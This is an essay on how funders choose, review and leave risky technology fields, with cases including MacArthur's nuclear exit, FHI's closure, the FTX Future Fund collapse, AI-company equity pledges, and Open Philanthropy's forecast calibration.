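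Some company would almost certainly have built powerful AI even without early concern about AI safety. Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google already had AI researchers in 2015, and Dario Amodei was working for the Chinese company Baidu. If the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had never worried about AI, many of them would have done similar research for one of these firms. Counting everything the two companies produced therefore overstates what early concern added to the race. Still, each new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, and early warnings about the importance of AI may have attracted ambitious people as well as cautious ones.

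MIRI says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". Although it was founded to speed AI up, it now calls for a halt, which is consistent with what Yudkowsky came to believe in 2002.

The race has also changed who can pay for safety. The OpenAI Foundation received 26% of OpenAI in the 2025 restructuring, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The stake is worth about $130 billion, roughly 13 times the assets of Good Ventures. The foundation has hired a senior manager from Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, to run its work on the life sciences. In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares* (2026). Such funds could end the field's dependence on Coefficient Giving. But their value depends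 on the value of the companies, so a researcher who concludes that AI development should slow down would be asking for money from a fund that could shrink if it did.

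## Reviewing the choice and leaving a technology

An institute's reasons for choosing a technology can stop being true. Other people may take up work that had been neglected, or new evidence may make the danger look larger, smaller or closer. The institute may lose the people who made it good at the work, or a large donor may arrive or leave. Any of these is a good reason to review the choice, though the institute may decide to stay, or to return to a technology it had dropped.

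### How the Foresight Institute changed its AI workshops

The Foresight Institute has changed the focus of its AI workshops several times. The workshops began when people were starting to worry about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most kinds of thinking. They moved from timing and coordination to computer security and cryptography once other groups had taken up AI governance.

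In 2023 Foresight added a workshop on whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain into software in enough detail to reproduce its thinking. One hope is that people could trust such a mind more easily than one a company trained from scratch. Sandberg, who had co-written FHI's roadmap for the technique, chaired the meeting. Foresight took up the subject because AI seemed to be arriving sooner and its community included people who knew both AI and neurotechnology.

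Foresight also considered reviving the coordination workshops, which could make sense even though the subject had become more crowded. If three times as many groups work on a problem that has become four times as important, another workshop is worth about a third more than before, assuming logarithmic returns. The case for brain emulation is weaker, because a technique that needs another 15 years won't help if AGI is five years away. Sandberg does report that many ideas that sounded visionary at a 2007 workshop are now practical.

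Foresight could change direction easily because it only had to invite different people to its next workshop. A funder that pays other people's salaries can do much more damage by leaving.

### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American grantmaker, had worked on international security since 1984, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. It gave about $100 million to the nuclear field between 2015 and 2020. Its nuclear programme was one of several "big bets", each with a time limit and a midpoint review. After a review in late 2020, the foundation decided to end the programme earlier than planned. In early 2021, it announced roughly $30 million in final grants over three years.

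MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that the largest share of the foundation's final funding, $12.8 million, went to ten established organisations, which could spend it as they liked while they looked for new donors. Nearly half found some replacement money, but most still doubted they could carry on as before, and a couple thought they or the whole field were in crisis. Another $5.5 million was meant to bring new kinds of people into the field, but a few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, partly because money was short.

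Estimates of the gap differ. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected a shortfall of about $5 million a year after 2023, once new donors such as Longview Philanthropy had filled part of the gap. MacArthur had been giving about $17 million a year, so this estimate implies that new donors would replace more than two-thirds of its funding. Todd (2024), in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, estimated that philanthropic funding had fallen from $50 million to $30 million a year. This suggests that new donors had not replaced that much, although the two estimates may count different donors.

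The harm depends heavily on how much of the field's money the departing funder provided. If its share was *s*, the remaining donors have to increase their giving by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*) of its current level to make up the loss. On Todd's figures, MacArthur's share was 40%, so the others would have to give two-thirds more. If its share had been 90%, they would have to give ten times as much as before.

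It is hard to see what had changed about nuclear weapons to justify MacArthur's leaving. Toma still considered the subject highly neglected, MacArthur was the largest foundation still in the field, and its own evaluators thought it had ended the programme at "a sensitive moment" of heightened global risk. An earlier evaluation had found no clear path from the foundation's work on weapons-grade uranium and plutonium to its long-term goals, but it did not cover the wider field. Disappointing results from one strategy are a reason to try another before leaving the field.

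In MacArthur's defence, a foundation that never leaves a subject cannot take up new ones, and MacArthur gave its grantees about three years to prepare. Toma also thought the departure gave the remaining donors and grantees a chance to reshape the field. MacArthur's staff concluded that a funder should plan the end of a programme from the start and tell grantees about it clearly. They also recommended that foundations still in a field keep coordinating with one another.

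### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI expected to leave most of its subjects eventually. Its staff looked for overlooked topics, showed that progress on them was possible, drew other researchers to them and then moved on. It handed its work on insurance models to a collaboration with another Oxford institute, and a separate Oxford programme continued its research on which jobs machines might take over. The AI governance team became independent in 2021, though mainly to escape restrictions that the philosophy faculty's administration imposed.

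FHI closed involuntarily on 16 April 2024, after the faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. Sandberg blames slow, rigid administration. He says one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the donor and the university had approved it. He was an insider, and the faculty might tell the story differently.

By then FHI had lost its lead researchers and many promising junior ones because of the hiring freeze. Sandberg says the junior researchers have gone on to do great things, and he describes a network of former staff and new nonprofits. The closure therefore probably did little harm to AI governance, which other organisations were also working on. It may have done more harm to younger subjects, such as FHI's programme on whether AI systems could be sentient. FHI was also a place where researchers from several new fields could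 visit and meet one another, and scattered former colleagues can't easily replace that.

### When a funder disappears overnight

Grantees of the FTX Future Fund had no time to prepare for the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's main donors. EA Forum's *Future Fund* records that the fund started in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. Nick Beckstead, who had prepared Open Philanthropy's nanotechnology study, ran it with four colleagues. When FTX collapsed in November, all five resigned and warned that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. Longterm Wiki puts the fund's commitments at about $160 million.

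The collapse affected research on pandemic preparedness, diagnostic tests and coronavirus vaccines, as well as AI safety. It also affected grants from outside the Future Fund, including a $5 million grant from a Bankman-Fried family foundation to the investigative news organisation ProPublica for reporting on pandemics. Fortune (2022) described recipients of Bankman-Fried's money as scrambling to replace it. The bankruptcy also led to demands that some grantees return money they had already received.

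An organisation can calculate how long its savings would last if it lost a donor. Suppose one donor provides three-quarters of its income, and it has saved enough to cover six months of spending. If that donor stops giving, the savings have to cover three-quarters of each month's costs, so they last eight months, which is barely enough time to apply to another funder and wait for an answer. If the donor provided only a quarter of the income, the same savings would last two years.

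Open Philanthropy invited emergency applications from affected groups working on AI safety, biosecurity and community building, and looked for other donors to help. It also raised its standard for grants. The higher standard was hard on applicants but reasonable, because less money was available and some projects that had been worth funding in October no longer were. Open Philanthropy also recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers.

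Effective altruists have learned not to rely too much on a single funder, according to Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative. But having several donors offers little protection if their wealth comes from the same place. If four donors each have an independent 10% chance of running out of money, the chance that all four do is one in 10,000, but it rises to 10% if they all hold shares in one company and a crash would ruin them together.

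### Sudden plenty

By 2026 much of the money that AI safety groups hoped for was in shares of AI companies. Anthropic's stock market debut valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to an Associated Press story that KSL published in November. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price. In February, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* had put the same pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge's value roughly tripled in nine months and could fall as quickly.

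Most of this money is not yet available. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The company matches employees' gifts of shares, so some may give a lot once they can. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors did, though he notes that few technology executives have given away everything they meant to.

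Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety instead of global health, animal welfare or something else. If a tenth of the founders' pledge went to AI safety over ten years, that would be about $1.1 billion a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving expected to commit to the field in 2026. A donor who expects this should consider giving sooner, before the best projects have other funders. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, reached the same conclusion about his own donations in December 2025.

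The OpenAI Foundation is further along, but it has spent little compared with its wealth. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", which it describes as preparing society for AI's risks so that people can benefit from it. At the end of that year its holdings in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or about $1 for every $4,000 it held. Its giving has since sped up. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported on 4 December 2026 that the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million.

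In June 2026, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. The grants cover biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba did not say how much would go to each area or who would receive it, and in early October the foundation's home page still listed his essay as the latest news on the programme. Some of the money may pay for air filters or research on schoolchildren, so the total is not a figure for AI safety in the narrow sense.

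In August the OpenAI Foundation was still looking for the first grantmaker for its model safety programme. In *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the foundation seeks someone who ranks opportunities by impact, tractability and neglectedness, much as Open Philanthropy did a decade earlier. The new grantmaker will face the same shortage of experienced staff as other funders, and will have to judge how neglected the field is while the foundation's own grants are making it less neglected.

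### Paying for scrutiny of one's own company

The harder problem is that much of this money comes from people who profit from the companies that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise. Some critics think the money will go to groups the companies are comfortable with. One EA Forum commenter predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but he and Cari Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Transformer, which reports Elmore's accusation, says Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.

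A funder may decline to support campaigns for a pause because it doubts they will work, so a refusal does not prove bias. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether financial interests influenced that doubt. Coefficient Giving could publish its general reasons for declining such work and ask people without AI shares to review a sample of its decisions.

Outside evaluators face a more direct conflict of interest. In February 2026 Anthropic updated its safety policy to recommend that independent bodies review major AI companies' safety claims, and it required that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who now works there and led the revision, acknowledged that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviews. An evaluator could own no Anthropic shares and take no money from the company, yet depend on its employees for most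 of its budget. A useful rule would also count employees' gifts and limit how much of an evaluator's funding could come from people at any one company.

Karnofsky favours helping companies adopt more and more measures that reduce risk without slowing them down. The case for this is good, because a company is much more likely to accept such a safeguard than to stop work, and its employees may know which safeguards are practical. Critics call his position motivated reasoning. He and his critics could each be right about different grants. These safeguards are worth funding, but somebody also has to investigate whether they are enough, and people whose wealth depends on continued growth have a reason not to investigate.

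Nonprofits may also change their work without being asked. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told The New Indian Express that they tend to move their programmes "toward where the money is". Anthropic wholly owns its new public benefit fund, which is a company rather than a nonprofit foundation, so Anthropic controls the fund's decisions and need not publish the tax returns a foundation would. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

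The OpenAI Foundation's independence is also in dispute. Vox Media quotes a critic who says the foundation and the company cannot live "under the same roof" with the mission in control. But several of the community groups that received the foundation's first unrestricted grants belonged to a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring. This is some evidence that the foundation will fund OpenAI's critics, though a grant can make a critic more reluctant to speak. A better test of the foundation's independence would be whether those groups kept criticising OpenAI after receiving the grants.

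Donors can give up some control. OpenAI put $7.5 million into The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the money does not affect how the fund selects projects, which typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million. The fund's managers may still hesitate to annoy a company they hope will give again. A single large gift, paid in advance, would reduce that worry. Selling any shares the fund holds in the company and investing the money elsewhere would also help, because the fund's income would no longer fall with the company's value.

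More money for AI safety could therefore leave some kinds of safety work as neglected as before. AI employees might give generously to technical research but not to campaigns for a pause or investigations of their employers. A funder with no stake in AI companies would then have a new advantage, since it could pay for work those donors would rather avoid.

### Checking old predictions

Funders can learn more from a review if they wrote down their expectations beforehand. Open Philanthropy's staff began recording numerical predictions about their grants in early 2016. For example, a grantmaker might predict a 70% chance that a group would have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 such predictions made by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were due, staff had scored 743 as true or false.

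| Probability given | Predictions scored | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 (11%) |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 (24%) |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 (27%) |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 (46%) |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 (64%) |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 (66%) |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 (69%) |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 (83%) |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 (63%) |

The staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning things they called 60–70% likely happened about 60–70% of the time, but they did badly when almost certain. If each of their eight boldest predictions had an independent 90% chance of coming true, the chance of five or fewer coming true would be about 4%. That suggests overconfidence, though one odd result among ten groups is less surprising.

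Calibration alone does not show much skill. About half of all the events happened, so somebody who answered 50% every time would have been well calibrated and useless. The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. If *p* is the probability given, and *y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is the average of

(*p* − *y*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, only slightly better than 0.25. Its median was better, at 0.160, because a minority of bad misses raised the average. For example, a 95% prediction that fails scores 0.90. Prieto attributed the modest result mainly to the fact that staff did not distinguish well between likely and unlikely events, perhaps because they made most predictions in seconds or minutes. He was unsure whether spending more time on them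 would be worthwhile.

The true accuracy may be worse. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and could choose easy questions or interpret unclear outcomes generously. A grantmaker who wants a grant approved has a reason to write 90% instead of 75%. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, many because staff scored them only when a grant came up for renewal. An uninvolved colleague could score a random sample with little effort.

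GiveWell did a similar review of its 660 grant forecasts from 2021 to 2023, 198 of which could be checked against results by then. Its staff thought the forecasts were reasonably accurate, but that the exercise still needed a lot of work before it would be really useful.

Most of Open Philanthropy's predictions covered less than three years and were about things like hiring or renewing a grant. A funder could predict all of these perfectly and still have picked the wrong technology, so it should also make predictions about the choice itself and decide in advance what it will do if they come true. For example, a funder in 2026 might estimate a 60% chance that people with shares in AI companies will provide most of AI safety's money by 2029. It could commit that, if this happens, it will move a fifth of its budget to work those donors avoid.

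Outside reviewers can ask questions that staff would rather not. MacArthur's evaluators held 62 interviews over 20 months, about half with non-grantees. Their findings were mixed, with only "some progress" on two of the foundation's four final goals. The nuclear programme was ending, so grantees had less reason than usual to flatter their funder. But the evaluators' task was to assess what the final grants had achieved and what others could learn from them, not whether MacArthur should have left. A review of that decision would have compared the programme with whatever the foundation funded instead.

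Funders can also publish their failures. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna says Coefficient Giving was too slow to act on lead poisoning, which it had identified as a possible focus in 2019, partly because it waited for more data. Her admission is useful because caution rarely looks like a mistake at the time. She also says that some science grants stalled or failed, but she names only a successful one, to David Baker. Other funders would learn more if she named the failed grants and said what the staff had expected of them. When a funder makes a large grant, it could commit to publishing its expectations and the outcome by a set date, so that it can't decide later to write only about the successes.
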